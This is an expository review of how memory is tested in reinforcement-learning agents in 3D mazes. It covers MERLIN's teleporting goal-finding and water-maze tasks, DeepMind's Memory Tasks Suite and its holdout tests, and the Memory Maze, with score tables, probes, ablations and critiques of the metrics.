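Besides a 64 × 64 colour image, the agent receives its own velocity, which the program calculates from how far the agent has moved since the last step. Without a correction, the velocity after a teleport would reveal the exact displacement. If the teleport took the agent seven units east and five north of the goal, the agent could return by moving seven west and five south without recognising anything on the way. Wayne and colleagues therefore set the velocity to zero across each teleport. The reward signals that the agent has reached the goal, but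 the agent has to use the images to work out where it has landed.

Remembering the goal raises an agent's score because it spends less of its 90 seconds searching, but searching quickly also raises the score. Suppose one agent takes 12 seconds to find the goal and then returns in 3.3 seconds each time, while another remembers nothing and takes 3.7 seconds every time. Both reach the goal 24 times, so we need the time of each visit to tell which agent remembered it.

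### The four variants

In the basic task, the agent can find its way by two kinds of landmark. Paintings and the patterns on walls and floors identify nearby places. Skyscrapers on the horizon give it a fixed point of reference.

The second variant removes the skyline, leaving only the nearby landmarks. The skyline may make the basic task too easy. According to *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022), DeepMind Lab's skyline makes it trivial for an agent to work out where it is, so the agent doesn't have to remember its position.

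The third variant has a 15 × 15 arena with up to seven rooms. Searches take longer there, so an agent has more to gain from remembering the goal.

In the fourth, the rooms have doors that open or close at random at every teleport, so a route that worked on the last visit may now be shut. The agent has to remember where the goal is and find another way to it, an idea that Wayne and colleagues took from the psychologist Edward Tolman.

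Each agent trained on all four variants at once, so the scores below come from agents that were not specialized for one kind of maze.

### Goal visits

The table gives the average number of goal visits in 90 seconds.

| Variant | MERLIN | RL-LSTM | RL-MEM | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40 | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| No skyline | 29 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| Large arena | 24 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| Changing doors | 32 | 19 | 19 | 24 |

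Wayne and colleagues trained ten copies of each agent. The standard deviation between copies was at most 1.4 visits, so chance differences between training runs don't explain MERLIN's lead.

The human figures are less certain because they come from only two people. Both were professional game testers who had practised the basic task and knew how each variant worked. They practised for another 15 minutes and then recorded 15 runs each. MERLIN matched them in the variant without the skyline and beat them in the other three, but people with more practice might have done better.

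RL-MEM's averages are the same as RL-LSTM's in all four variants. An external memory with room for the whole episode therefore did not measurably help when the agent had to learn from reward what to write in it.

With the skyline removed, MERLIN made 11 fewer visits to the goal, while the reward-trained agents made as many as before. This would be expected if MERLIN remembered where the goal was and the others searched for it afresh each time, because knowing your own position is much more useful if you also know where the goal is. The reward-trained agents may instead have never learned to use the skyline. Either way, MERLIN's lead without the skyline shrank to five visits, which better searching could explain.

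MERLIN's lead over RL-LSTM is proportionally larger in the large arena, which has 1.86 times the area of the basic one but is only 1.36 times as wide. A search from scratch should take longer roughly in proportion to the area, which would cut RL-LSTM's 24 visits to about 13. A direct walk takes longer in proportion to the width, which would cut MERLIN's 40 visits to about 29. The actual figures were 11 and 24, both a little lower than these rough estimates. But RL-LSTM lost 54% of its visits and MERLIN only 40%, which fits the idea that MERLIN was walking to a known place.

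Changing doors reduced visits by 20% for MERLIN, 21% for the reward-trained agents and 23% for the testers. If MERLIN had depended on repeating fixed routes, its visits should have fallen more than those of agents that search from scratch. The drop looks more like the usual effect of having to walk around closed doors.

### Which agents got faster

To find out whether the agents remembered the goal, Wayne and colleagues measured how many steps each one took from a teleport to the goal. They ran all three agents in the same 200 large test mazes and averaged the times by visit number:

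T(n) = (1/|M|) Σ_{m ∈ M} t_m(n)

Here t_m(n) is the number of steps an agent took to make its n-th visit to the goal in maze m, and M is the set of mazes included in the average. T(1) is the average number of steps in the first search, and T(2) is the average in the first return. Wayne and colleagues included a maze only if all three agents had reached the goal there more than ten times.

Only MERLIN found the goal faster on later visits. RL-LSTM and RL-MEM did not, although they reached it an average of 11 times per episode.

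With the filter, every average up to the tenth visit covers the same mazes, which prevents the pooling problem that can distort the first-to-later latency ratio.

Choosing mazes by the agents' own results could create a new bias, but it doesn't produce a false improvement here. An agent passes the filter if its first 11 visits fit into the episode:

t(1) + t(2) + … + t(11) ≤ 90 seconds

The order of the times doesn't affect this sum. A memoryless agent's first search is no different from its later ones, so the filter is as likely to remove a long first search as a long tenth one. The agent's average times therefore stay level, and the filter can't explain why MERLIN's fell. This argument doesn't apply to visits after the eleventh, because an agent reaches them only if it has time left.

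The filter limits which mazes the result applies to. RL-LSTM and RL-MEM averaged 11 visits, and the filter kept only mazes where both made at least 11, so it probably removed about half of the mazes or more. In the remaining mazes, these weak agents did well, averaging no more than 8.2 seconds per visit. MERLIN's improvement might be larger in harder mazes, where the first search takes longer, or smaller if the goal's position is harder to remember there.

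The filter makes the negative result for the reward-trained agents more convincing. It favours the episodes in which they made the most visits, and any quick returns would have helped them qualify, yet they still showed no improvement. Short first searches leave less room for improvement, but MERLIN improved in the same mazes.

RL-LSTM therefore scored well without showing evidence that it remembered the goal. In the large arena, it made 58% as many visits as the human testers. Dhiman and colleagues had also found good scores without evidence of goal memory in their unseen mazes. An agent can score well without this memory by moving efficiently, checking rooms systematically and recognising the goal from a distance. It may even remember which rooms it has checked during one search but not use that information in the next.

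The time analysis covers only the large arena. In the other three variants, the evidence about each agent's memory comes from its score and from comparisons such as the one with and without the skyline.

MERLIN could have returned to the goal faster because it remembered where the goal was, how the corridors connected, or both. Moving the goal halfway through an episode would help to separate these explanations. If MERLIN had learned how the corridors connected, it should find the new goal faster than it found the first one.

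### Reading the goal's position from the agent

Wayne and colleagues next trained probes to read the goal's position in the large arena from each agent's internal state. For MERLIN, the probe received the current state variable, the state of the predictor's LSTM and the records the predictor had just retrieved. Its average error was 1.67 units, summing horizontal and vertical distance. If the goal were equally likely to be anywhere in a 15 × 15 grid, always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 7.5 units.

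The probe became more accurate as MERLIN made more visits. Because the maze was new and the probe's weights were fixed, the improvement had to come from information MERLIN had gathered during the episode.

As a control, they trained another probe on the output of MERLIN's image network alone. It located the goal much less accurately, so the current view did not contain all the information. Probes on RL-LSTM and RL-MEM also did worse than the one on MERLIN's full state. This comparison is uneven because MERLIN's probe received about 1,900 numbers as input, compared with 512 for RL-LSTM and about 1,100 for RL-MEM. But a probe on a larger state can't locate the goal unless the state contains that information, and the reward-trained agents' slow returns to the goal also suggest that they remembered less about its location.

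Mirowski and colleagues had used probes to read an agent's own position, but an agent could do well on that measure without returning to the goal any faster. The goal's position is a better target because the agent needs it to return. Wayne and colleagues also read out the goal's direction and distance relative to the agent, which are even closer to what it needs to choose a turn. MERLIN's state gave much better results than the other agents' states on both measures.

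MERLIN's predictions of future reward are further evidence that it remembered the maze. They rose as the agent approached the goal, even while the goal was out of sight, and they were more accurate along the way than those of RL-LSTM and RL-MEM. An agent that didn't remember the maze might still raise its prediction at every doorway if it had learned that doorways often lead to goals, but RL-LSTM and RL-MEM could have learned the same rule.

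### What MERLIN retrieved on the way

At every step, MERLIN's predictor searches the external memory with three different keys. Wayne and colleagues call these searches read heads. Each row of the memory was written at a known place in the maze, so they could map what each head retrieved as the agent walked.

One head retrieved records from places just ahead of the agent. Another retrieved records from around the goal. The third switched between important places on the route, especially the doorways near the goal's room. Nobody had programmed this division of labour, and it appeared in all five copies of MERLIN that the researchers examined. They analysed at least 1,200 trips of 50 steps or more for each copy, leaving out the first 100 steps of every episode so that the agent had usually already found the goal.

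Wayne and colleagues describe this as evidence of hierarchical, goal-directed behaviour, in which the agent goes to a doorway as a step towards the goal. The pattern fits that description, but it also has a simpler explanation. The heads belong to the predictor, which is trained to forecast accurately. A record of the next stretch of corridor helps it forecast the next image, and a record of the goal helps it forecast the next reward. Training could therefore lead the predictor to retrieve both even if the policy never planned a route.

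The policy has its own read head and also receives the predictor's current state variable, so the retrieved information can reach it. An experimenter could test whether the policy uses that information by replacing the doorway records with records from another maze and checking whether the agent takes a wrong turn.

### Removing parts and lengthening the training window

Ablations come closer to showing what MERLIN needs. Wayne and colleagues trained versions of the agent with one part missing from the start.

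Removing MERLIN's external memory badly hurt its performance, even though it kept its predictive training and an LSTM in both the predictor and the policy. RL-MEM, which has the external memory but not the predictive training, also fell far short of the complete agent. In these tasks, each part therefore seems to depend on the other.

Performance also depended on how much weight the predictor's training gave to predicting rewards relative to predicting observations. It was about equally good across a broad middle range of weights and collapsed at the extremes. With very little weight on reward, the state variables did not encode it, and with too much they encoded nothing else. The weight that gave the sharpest reconstructions of the maze did not give the best navigation.

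The least harmful ablation concerned a feature called retroactive updating. MERLIN's record of step t has two halves. The first is the state variable z_t, and the second is a running summary of what came afterwards:

(1 − γ) Σ_{t′ > t} γ^(t′−t) z_{t′}

With γ = 0.96, a step's weight in the summary halves every 17 steps, or about 1.1 seconds. If the agent passes through a doorway and soon reaches the goal, the record of the doorway will include some information about the goal. When the agent later retrieves that record, it learns where the doorway leads. Without this feature, MERLIN took longer to learn and its final performance was slightly worse.

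Another of their tasks shows how much information the retroactive half of the record can hold. The agent had to find out by trial which of eight objects were worth collecting. A probe was 63% accurate at predicting whether an object's value was positive when it received only the state variable from just before the agent first collected that object. With the retroactive half of the record, it was 93% accurate.

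The main alternative explanation for the reward-trained agents' failure is the training window. It covered 20 steps, while RL-LSTM's visits to the goal in the large arena were about 123 steps apart (1,350/11). Training could therefore rarely link a quick return to the goal with the earlier step at which the agent stored its position. MERLIN had the same window, but its predictor could learn before a reward arrived.

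A window ten times longer covers 200 steps, enough for a typical visit and the one before it. It improved the scores of both reward-trained agents on the navigation tasks, so the short window was part of their problem, but they still scored below MERLIN. The improvement doesn't show that they had begun to remember the goal, because an agent trained with a longer window can also learn to search a maze more systematically. Repeating the time-to-goal analysis with these agents would distinguish better memory from better searching.

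In all four variants, the agent earns 10 points at the location it has to remember, so a large reward marks the event worth storing. Wayne and colleagues removed that cue in a test based on the T-maze. The agent first saw two objects, one in each arm, while collecting unrelated apples. It then walked down a long corridor collecting more apples. The program then teleported it back to the maze, where the doors were now shut and a glass case displayed one of the two objects. The agent earned 10 points for opening the door to the matching object and could choose only once. MERLIN learned to choose correctly, even though the walk lasted longer than its training window, so it had stored the object's location before that location affected its reward. The reward-trained agents did no better than chance.

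### Three water mazes in six minutes

In the goal-finding tasks, the agent has only one maze to remember at a time, but in *Episodic Water Mazes*, another of Wayne and colleagues' tasks, it has three. Each is a round arena in the style of Morris's pool, with an invisible platform at a random position and paintings on the wall as landmarks. The colour of the wall identifies the maze.

When the agent steps on the platform, the platform rises and the agent collects five rewards of 1 point. The program then picks one of the three mazes at random and teleports the agent to a random place in it. This continues for six minutes. An agent that remembered only the last platform could use that memory after only about a third of teleports, when it landed in the same maze again. The chance that none of the next three teleports leads to a given maze is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so the agent may have to remember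 a platform through several visits to other mazes.

Six minutes is 5,400 steps, four times the number of rows in MERLIN's memory. When the memory is full, each new record replaces the row that the agent has used least, so MERLIN risks losing a useful record unless it keeps retrieving it.

MERLIN's time to find the platform fell sharply as it made more successful visits to a maze of a given colour. In the episode that Wayne and colleagues plotted, it wandered widely on its first visit to each maze and later took direct paths to the platform. Visits should be counted separately for each maze, because the agent's tenth visit overall may be only its second to the red maze, and an average over all visits would mix first searches with returns.

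Extending the window tenfold made no difference for the reward-trained agents in this task. Wayne and colleagues attribute this to the long gaps between visits to the same maze, particularly early in training, when an agent takes a long time to find each platform.

An agent can return to a platform faster by knowing only part of its location. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent in a single DeepMind Lab water maze, where the platform stays put and the agent restarts at random positions. On its first attempt, the agent searched in various places. On later attempts, it moved along a circle at the platform's distance from the centre until it hit the platform. It had apparently remembered how far out the platform was but not in which direction. A first-to-later ratio would detect this memory but would not distinguish it from memory for the exact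 place. Plots of the agent's path show the difference, and so would the removed-platform test that psychologists use with rats.

Wayne and colleagues' task doesn't show whether MERLIN uses the wall colour or some other difference between the mazes to recall the right platform. The researchers could test this by swapping the colours of two mazes partway through an episode. An agent that relies on colour should then search where the platform is in the other maze.

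*Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* (2025) varies this link between a maze and its label. It uses simulated water mazes on a 4 × 4 grid, which makes perception much easier. The agent explores each new maze for five trials and later returns to mazes it has explored. In one version, a maze has a different label when the agent returns, but the platform is in the same place. The agent can no longer find the right record by matching labels, so it has to learn which labels belong together.

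### Later scores on similar tasks

DMLab-30 includes public goal-finding and water-maze levels similar to Wayne and colleagues' tasks. A modified transformer later matched MERLIN on this collection. The levels may not be identical to the original tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly with MERLIN's visit counts. The scores do show which of these tasks became easier as training methods improved.

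*Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares five agents after 10 billion frames of training, on a scale where a human scores 100. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives unscaled scores for the agents IMPALA and Dreamer. IMPALA is designed to train on very large amounts of experience. Dreamer, like MERLIN's predictor, learns mainly by reconstructing its observations.

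| Level | Five agents, human = 100 | IMPALA, 100 million steps | IMPALA, 1 billion | IMPALA, 10 billion | Dreamer, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-finding, small | 124–138 | 196.1 | 302.8 | 482.0 | 372.8 |
| Goal-finding, large | 77–91 | 64.2 | 137.8 | 316.0 | 116.7 |
| Obstructed goals, small | 115–133 | 118.0 | 214.9 | 372.0 | 224.6 |
| Obstructed goals, large | 72–85 | 23.7 | 57.9 | 102.0 | 52.8 |
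| Water maze | 42–46 | 23.6 | 50.1 | 47.0 | 26.1 |

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* describes DMLab's memory tasks as largely solved by IMPALA and another recurrent agent. That is fair for the small goal-finding levels, where all five agents beat the human score, but not for the water maze, where they scored less than half as much as a human. Training IMPALA for 10 billion steps instead of 1 billion more than doubled its score for finding goals in large mazes but did not improve its water-maze score.

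With the same 100 million steps, Dreamer scored almost twice as much as IMPALA on both goal-finding levels. This fits Wayne and colleagues' view that reconstructing observations helps an agent learn what to store. In the water maze, Dreamer led by only 2.5 points. The two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reconstruction.

The agents may have scored low in the water maze even though they remembered where the platform was. Nothing visible marks it, so the first search may have taken most of their time and left little for returns. Average times by visit number, like those for MERLIN, would show whether the agents were slow to find the platform or slow to return to it.

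Parisotto and colleagues provide some evidence that reward alone can train an agent for a teleporting task. In their maze, the agent looks for an apple among blocks. Each time it reaches the apple, the program teleports the agent and leaves the apple in place. They trained several networks 25 times each, with different settings and no extra prediction objective. After 2 billion steps, their modified transformer had reached the human score in ten runs, and none of the other networks, including the LSTM, had reached it in any. But these are again total scores, so part of the transformer's lead could come from finding the apple faster the first time.

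## Larger spaces and new objects: DeepMind's Memory Tasks Suite

MERLIN returned to goals in mazes it had never seen, but it had trained in mazes of the same sizes. An agent might remember a goal only in spaces like those it trained in. In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, Fortunato, Tan and colleagues (2019) built 13 tasks whose size and content change after training. They objected that researchers usually scored reinforcement-learning agents on the same tasks used for training, while the rest of machine learning keeps separate data for testing. A few researchers had begun to use unfamiliar levels, but not to test memory in particular.

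### What changes after training

| Tasks | What the agent has to remember | Change in size | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visuomotor mapping | The direction that goes with each picture | Number of trials | Pictures |
| Continuous recognition | Which pictures it has already seen | Number of trials | Pictures |
| Change detection | A coloured pattern | Delay | Colours |
| What then where | A digit, then its place on the screen | Delay | Digits |
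| Spot the Difference: Basic, Passive | The colours of blocks in another room | Delay | Colours |
| Spot the Difference: Multi-Object | The same, with more blocks | Number of blocks | Colours |
| Spot the Difference: Motion | How each block moved | Delay | Movements |
| Goal navigation (four tasks) | Where the goal is | Size of the arena | Where goals can appear |
| Transitive inference | The order of a chain of objects, shown in pairs | Length of the chain | Colours |

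Agents train on a small and a large version of each task, each equally likely. One holdout test uses a medium version and the other an extra-large one. In three of the navigation tasks, for example, the arena measures 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 units in training, and 15 × 15 and 25 × 25 in the two holdout tests.

The medium test should detect an agent that has learned a separate routine for each training size, and the extra-large test one whose memory fails when a task demands more than training did, like the transformer of Cherepanov and colleagues that failed in longer corridors. New colours and pictures help detect an agent that has only learned to respond to particular images.

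Both holdout tests change the objects as well as the size, so either change could explain a low score. Because the two tests use the same new objects, a drop in score from the medium test to the extra-large one should come from size. A drop from training to the medium test is more likely to come from the new objects, provided the agent can handle a size between two it trained on.

### Visible and invisible goals

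The navigation tasks use teleportation, with a new goal position in each episode. Fortunato and colleagues took the idea from the Morris water maze. The four versions differ in what the agent can see:

- In the empty arena, the goal is invisible and the agent can find its bearings only from the sky and distant scenery.
- A second arena adds buildings, which serve as landmarks. They stand in the same places in every episode, and the goal is still invisible.
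- A third has the same kind of buildings, but an oval object marks the goal.
- The generated maze also has a visible goal, and its layout is new in every episode.

When the goal is invisible, the agent cannot recognise it until it gets there, so it has to remember the goal's position relative to its surroundings. When the goal is visible, the agent has to remember much less. It needs to remember the goal only while something blocks the view, and a rough direction is enough, since it can walk straight to the goal once it is in sight. The generated maze makes up for this by requiring the agent to remember the corridors as well.

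### The Memory Recall Agent

Fortunato and colleagues also built an agent for the suite, the Memory Recall Agent, which combines an LSTM with an external memory. At every step it writes a row containing a summary of the image, p_i, the LSTM's state, v_i, and a key computed from both:

k_i = W[p_i, v_i] + b

To read from the memory, it computes a search key q_t from the current image and the LSTM's previous state. It then finds the ten rows with the closest keys and averages their stored LSTM states, giving more weight to closer matches:

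m_t = Σ_j w_j v_j, where w_j ∝ 1 / (ε + ‖q_t − k_j‖²)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The LSTM receives m_t together with the current image.

Training can adjust W and b whenever the agent retrieves a row, however long ago the agent wrote it, because the update skips the steps in between. This avoids part of the training-window problem. But the update does not reach p_i or v_i, so the agent learns from it how to label its records but not what to store in them. Without this feature, the agent did worse on five tasks and about the same on the rest.

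The Memory Recall Agent learns what to put in its records partly through an extra prediction task, in which it has to pick out the summary of a later image among summaries of other images in the same episode. MERLIN had to reconstruct each observation instead. The experimenters also tried reconstruction in place of this contrastive prediction, and trained versions without the LSTM, the external memory or the extra objective.

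### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar goals

The table shows points per episode in the two arenas with buildings. Agents' scores are averages over three training runs.

| Agent | Invisible: training | Invisible: medium | Invisible: extra-large | Visible: training | Visible: medium | Visible: extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Memoryless | 9.30 | 1.80 | 0.28 | 12.27 | 3.74 | 0.14 |
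| LSTM | 27.22 | 2.01 | 0.79 | 28.72 | 11.37 | 2.66 |
| LSTM + external memory | 30.15 | 3.10 | 1.17 | 30.92 | 11.74 | 3.29 |
| Memory Recall Agent | 30.51 | 2.39 | 1.09 | 32.45 | 12.66 | 3.38 |
| LSTM + external memory + reconstruction | 32.10 | 2.75 | 1.17 | 35.95 | 25.16 | 12.54 |
| Human | 17.37 | 12.40 | 4.90 | 23.60 | 23.50 | 14.30 |

The training scores suggest that the LSTM agent remembered the goal. Its score was only 5% lower when the goal was invisible than when it was visible, while the memoryless agent's was 24% lower. Hiding the goal lowers the score only slightly if the agent has to search for it just once per episode.

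Fortunato and colleagues also plotted how long the Memory Recall Agent took to reach the invisible goal among buildings on each visit. Its times got shorter from visit to visit, and they infer that it had learned the goal's location and not just a route. This is good evidence for the training arenas, where the agent scored about 30 points per episode, but much weaker evidence for the extra-large arena, where it scored 1.09. If each visit earns one point, few episodes in the extra-large arena can have included many visits, so the averages for later visits probably come from episodes with easy goals. Wayne and colleagues' filter prevented this distortion.

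In the medium arena, the LSTM agent's score for the invisible goal fell by 93%, while the human score fell by only 29%. The arena's size is unlikely to be the cause, since 15 × 15 lies between the two training sizes. But the goal was always in the northwest or southeast quarter during training, and always in one of the other two quarters in the holdout tests. An agent that has learned to search only the training quarters may never find the goal, so it would have no location to remember.

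The results with a visible goal fit this explanation. The LSTM agent's score in the medium arena fell less, by 60%, perhaps because an agent can see the goal while searching in the wrong place. The buildings may also have lowered scores, because they never moved during training. The agents had trained on only two arrangements, one for each size, so the medium arena may have been in effect a new layout. An experimenter could separate these causes by changing the size while keeping the goal in the familiar quarters, and then moving the goal to other quarters while keeping a familiar size.

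Layouts in the generated maze varied throughout training, so fixed buildings can't explain the results there. The goal was always in the northern half during training and in the southern half afterwards.

| Agent | Training | Medium | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 174.6 | 43.6 | 11.9 |
| LSTM | 463.4 | 27.1 | 6.5 |
| LSTM + external memory | 523.1 | 22.4 | 7.8 |
| Memory Recall Agent | 546.1 | 40.6 | 14.2 |
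| Human | 364 (small), 104 (large) | 198 | 86 |

The LSTM agent scored more than twice as high as the memoryless agent in training but lower in both holdout tests. It may have used its memory for search routines that suited northern goals but were useless for southern ones. With only three training runs, the difference in the extra-large maze could be due to chance, but the difference in the medium maze is large compared with the variation between runs.

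### Scores relative to humans

People also find fewer goals in a larger arena, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's memory has got worse. Fortunato and colleagues therefore calculate a human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

An agent that acts at random gets 0 and one that matches the human gets 100. For the invisible goal among buildings, the LSTM agent's score is

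- (27.22 − 0.95) / (17.37 − 0.95) = 160% in training
- (2.01 − 0.53) / (12.40 − 0.53) = 12% in the medium arena
- (0.79 − 0.20) / (4.90 − 0.20) = 13% in the extra-large arena.

Between the medium and extra-large arenas, the agent's raw score fell by 61% and the human score by 60%, so the normalised score barely changed. With a visible goal, however, the normalised scores were 123%, 47% and 17%, so the larger arena hurt the agent more than it hurt people.

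Normalised scores are unreliable when the human score is close to zero. In the empty arena, the human average was 4.90 in training, 1.70 in the medium test and 0.30 in the extra-large test. The last figure comes from ten runs and has a standard error of 0.30, consistent with one run scoring three points and the other nine scoring none. The Memory Recall Agent scored 0.07 in the extra-large test, or about one point every 14 episodes, yet its normalised score is 15%.

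The choice of zero point can also make normalised scores misleading. In change detection, the agent says whether two patterns differ, so guessing should give about 25 correct answers in 50 trials. The memoryless agent scored 26.40. The random agent, which sets the zero point, scored 0.00, probably because it rarely completed an answer. The human, who sets the 100% point, scored 47.60, so guessing earns the memoryless agent a normalised score of 55%. For judging memory, the memoryless agent's score would be a better zero point, as in the calculation that Tao and colleagues' work suggests for POBAX.

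### Spot the Difference and failures to look

If an agent never finds the goal in a navigation task, the task can't test whether it would have remembered the goal. Spot the Difference has a control for this kind of failure. The agent starts in a room with two coloured blocks, walks down a corridor, and enters a second room, where it has to identify which block has changed colour. Gates in the corridor hold the agent for 0 or 10 seconds in training, and for 5 or 15 seconds in the holdout tests.

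In the Basic version, the agent can walk to the second room without looking at the blocks in the first. On the project's website, *Memory Tasks Suite*, Fortunato and colleagues describe Passive as a simplified version that puts those blocks right beside the corridor entrance, so the agent always sees them on its way out.

| Agent | Basic: training | Passive: training | Passive: medium | Passive: extra-large |
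|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| LSTM + external memory | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Human | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The LSTM agent scored 0.95 on Passive, which shows that it could recognise the colours, store them and compare them later. On Basic it scored the same as the memoryless agent, about what guessing would give, because it hadn't learned to look. Ni and colleagues' agents had similar trouble when the sign in the T-maze was behind them. Judging by Basic alone, one would wrongly conclude that the LSTM agent had no useful memory.

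The Passive holdout scores also show that new colours were harder for the LSTM agent than a longer delay. Its score fell by 0.10 when the colours changed and the delay was 5 seconds, and by almost nothing more when the delay rose to 15 seconds.

Some agents did learn to look. A version of the Memory Recall Agent without the LSTM scored 0.93 on Basic in training, and the complete agent scored 0.81 and 0.78 on the holdout tests. The version without the LSTM scored only 0.44 in training when reconstruction replaced contrastive prediction, so the external memory was not enough without a suitable training objective.

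Passive works as a control only when an agent succeeds. The memoryless agent's low score could result from trouble reaching the second room and choosing a block in time, as well as from its lack of memory. The navigation tasks have no equivalent version, but one would be easy to make. The program could start each episode with the agent at the goal, then teleport it away and measure how long it takes to return.

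### Which components helped on larger versions

Averaged over all 13 tasks, the Memory Recall Agent had the highest human-normalised score in training (92.9%) and in both holdout tests (56.2% and 52.6%). The LSTM agent scored 73.0%, 40.2% and 35.6%. Adding external memory helped on average, but Fortunato and colleagues found that it improved scores on nine of the 13 tasks in training and on only six in each holdout test.

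The LSTM also did not always help. In the arena with buildings and a visible goal, the Memory Recall Agent scored about the same in training with the LSTM (32.45) as without it (31.87). But the version without the LSTM scored higher in the medium arena, 22.99 to 12.66, and in the extra-large arena, 9.83 to 3.38.

Reconstruction produced a similar reversal. Adding it to an agent with external memory and no LSTM raised the score for the invisible goal among buildings from 9.95 to 12.29 in training but lowered it from 1.54 to 0.70 in the medium arena. For the visible goal, it raised the medium-arena score from 1.52 to 23.42. A component's benefit therefore depended on the task as well as the size of the arena.

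External memory worked reliably in visuomotor mapping. The LSTM agent with external memory scored a perfect 50 in training and 72.32 out of 75 on a longer test with new pictures, where the plain LSTM agent scored 32.34. Fortunato and colleagues had expected this, because an agent can solve the task by storing single images and finding exact matches. Finding a goal in a new part of a larger arena also requires searching, and stored images can't help until the agent has found the goal once.

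These comparisons are limited because all versions of the agent shared the same settings, which the researchers tuned very little for the navigation tasks. A component may have failed because the settings didn't suit it. Others can't easily check this by rerunning the agents, because *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) lists the paper among several whose agent code is not public, although the tasks are.

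Later agents have handled much larger changes in simpler tests. The agent in *ELMUR* (2025), which has external memory, trained on T-mazes using three segments of ten steps and then succeeded in every test, including corridors of up to a million steps. A longer corridor doesn't make the cue harder to find, so this test measures how long the agent can retain it. Shchendrigin and colleagues found that an LSTM agent adapted better than the other agents they tested when the number and length of T-maze corridors changed. The LSTM agent's poor results in the larger arenas therefore don't prove that LSTMs can't remember for longer than training required.

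*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* criticises the suite for starting agents far from the goal, which mixes the difficulty of exploring with that of remembering. The holdout scores support this criticism, since the agents did worst where the goal was invisible and in an unfamiliar part of the arena. The paper also objects that the tasks tend to require very little memory, such as one bit or one position. That is true of the arenas with fixed buildings, where the goal's position is the only new fact in each episode, but in visuomotor mapping the agent must remember a growing list of facts, and in the generated maze it must remember a layout.

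## Finding named objects again: the Memory Maze

Jurgis Pasukonis, Timothy Lillicrap and Danijar Hafner criticised Fortunato and colleagues' suite for its distant goals and small memory demands, and introduced the Memory Maze as an alternative in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*. Each episode takes place in a new maze with several coloured objects, which the agent has to visit in the order the program names them. The program never teleports the agent, so the agent has to keep track of its own position as it walks between objects.

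### A short episode

At each step the agent receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the view ahead and chooses one of six actions for walking and turning. The colour of the border around the image shows which object to reach. Touching that object earns 1 point, and the program then picks another at random. Touching the wrong object has no effect. The walls and objects stay in place for a fixed number of steps, and the score is the number of targets the agent reaches in that time.

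An invented episode with three objects might begin like this:

| Trip | Target | What the agent knows | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Nothing yet; it searches and passes blue on the way | 80 |
| 2 | Blue | It saw blue on trip 1 | 30 |
| 3 | Green | It has not seen green; it searches the other rooms | 70 |
| 4 | Red | It has been to red | 30 |
| 5 | Blue | It has been to blue | 25 |

An agent without memory would have to search on all five trips, while an agent with memory has to search only on trips 1 and 3. On trip 2 it visits blue for the first time, but it can already recall where blue is. The first-to-later latency ratio therefore depends on how trip 2 is counted. The ratio is 60/27.5 = 2.2 if trips 1, 2 and 3 count as first finds, and 75/28.3 = 2.6 if only the searches do.

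Each trip starts where the last one ended, so an agent could memorise the route between each pair of objects instead of forming a map. Counting each direction separately, the smallest maze has six routes between its three objects, and the largest has 30 between its six. A human player reached about 26 targets per episode in the smallest maze and 68 in the largest, enough to travel each route about four times in the smallest but only about twice in the largest. Memorising routes is therefore much less useful in the largest maze.

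### Four sizes

| Maze | Objects | Rooms | Steps per episode | Steps per target, human | Steps between visits to the same object, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 3 | 3–4 | 1,000 | 38 | 114 |
| 11 × 11 | 4 | 4–6 | 2,000 | 45 | 181 |
| 13 × 13 | 5 | 5–6 | 3,000 | 54 | 270 |
| 15 × 15 | 6 | 9 | 4,000 | 59 | 355 |

The last two columns are calculated from the human scores. In the largest maze, 4,000 steps divided by 67.7 targets is about 59 steps per target. Each of the six objects is the target once every six trips on average, so about 355 steps pass between visits to the same object. The player may see the object between visits, which would refresh their memory of where it is.

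The agent also has more to remember in the largest maze. If an object can stand on any of the 81 squares in the maze's nine rooms, specifying the positions of all six objects takes up to 38 bits, compared with almost 21 bits for the card game, and the agent has to remember the walls as well. Because the delay, the number of objects and the area all increase together, it's unclear which of them lowers scores in larger mazes. Putting three objects in the 15 × 15 maze would help to separate their effects.

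According to the *Memory Maze* documentation on PyPI, the mazes come from the same generator as those in DMLab-30, and the 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 sizes correspond to DMLab-30's small and large variants. Unlike DeepMind Lab, the Memory Maze has no skyline.

### The scores in 2022

Pasukonis and colleagues tested IMPALA and the second version of Dreamer. Dreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts what will follow each action, and trains its policy on sequences generated by that model.

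Dreamer's world model trained on pieces of experience 48 steps long and began each one with a blank internal state. In a modified version, the state at the end of one piece became the starting state for the next. Each piece was still 48 steps long, but the network could learn to use a state that contained information from earlier pieces.

| Player | 9 × 9 | 11 × 11 | 13 × 13 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
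| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, also trained to predict object positions | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Oracle, which receives the whole layout | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |

The agents' scores are averages over five training runs of 100 million steps. Without extra training on object positions, agents beat the human only in the smallest maze. In the largest maze, IMPALA did best, and four times as much training raised its score only to 27.7.

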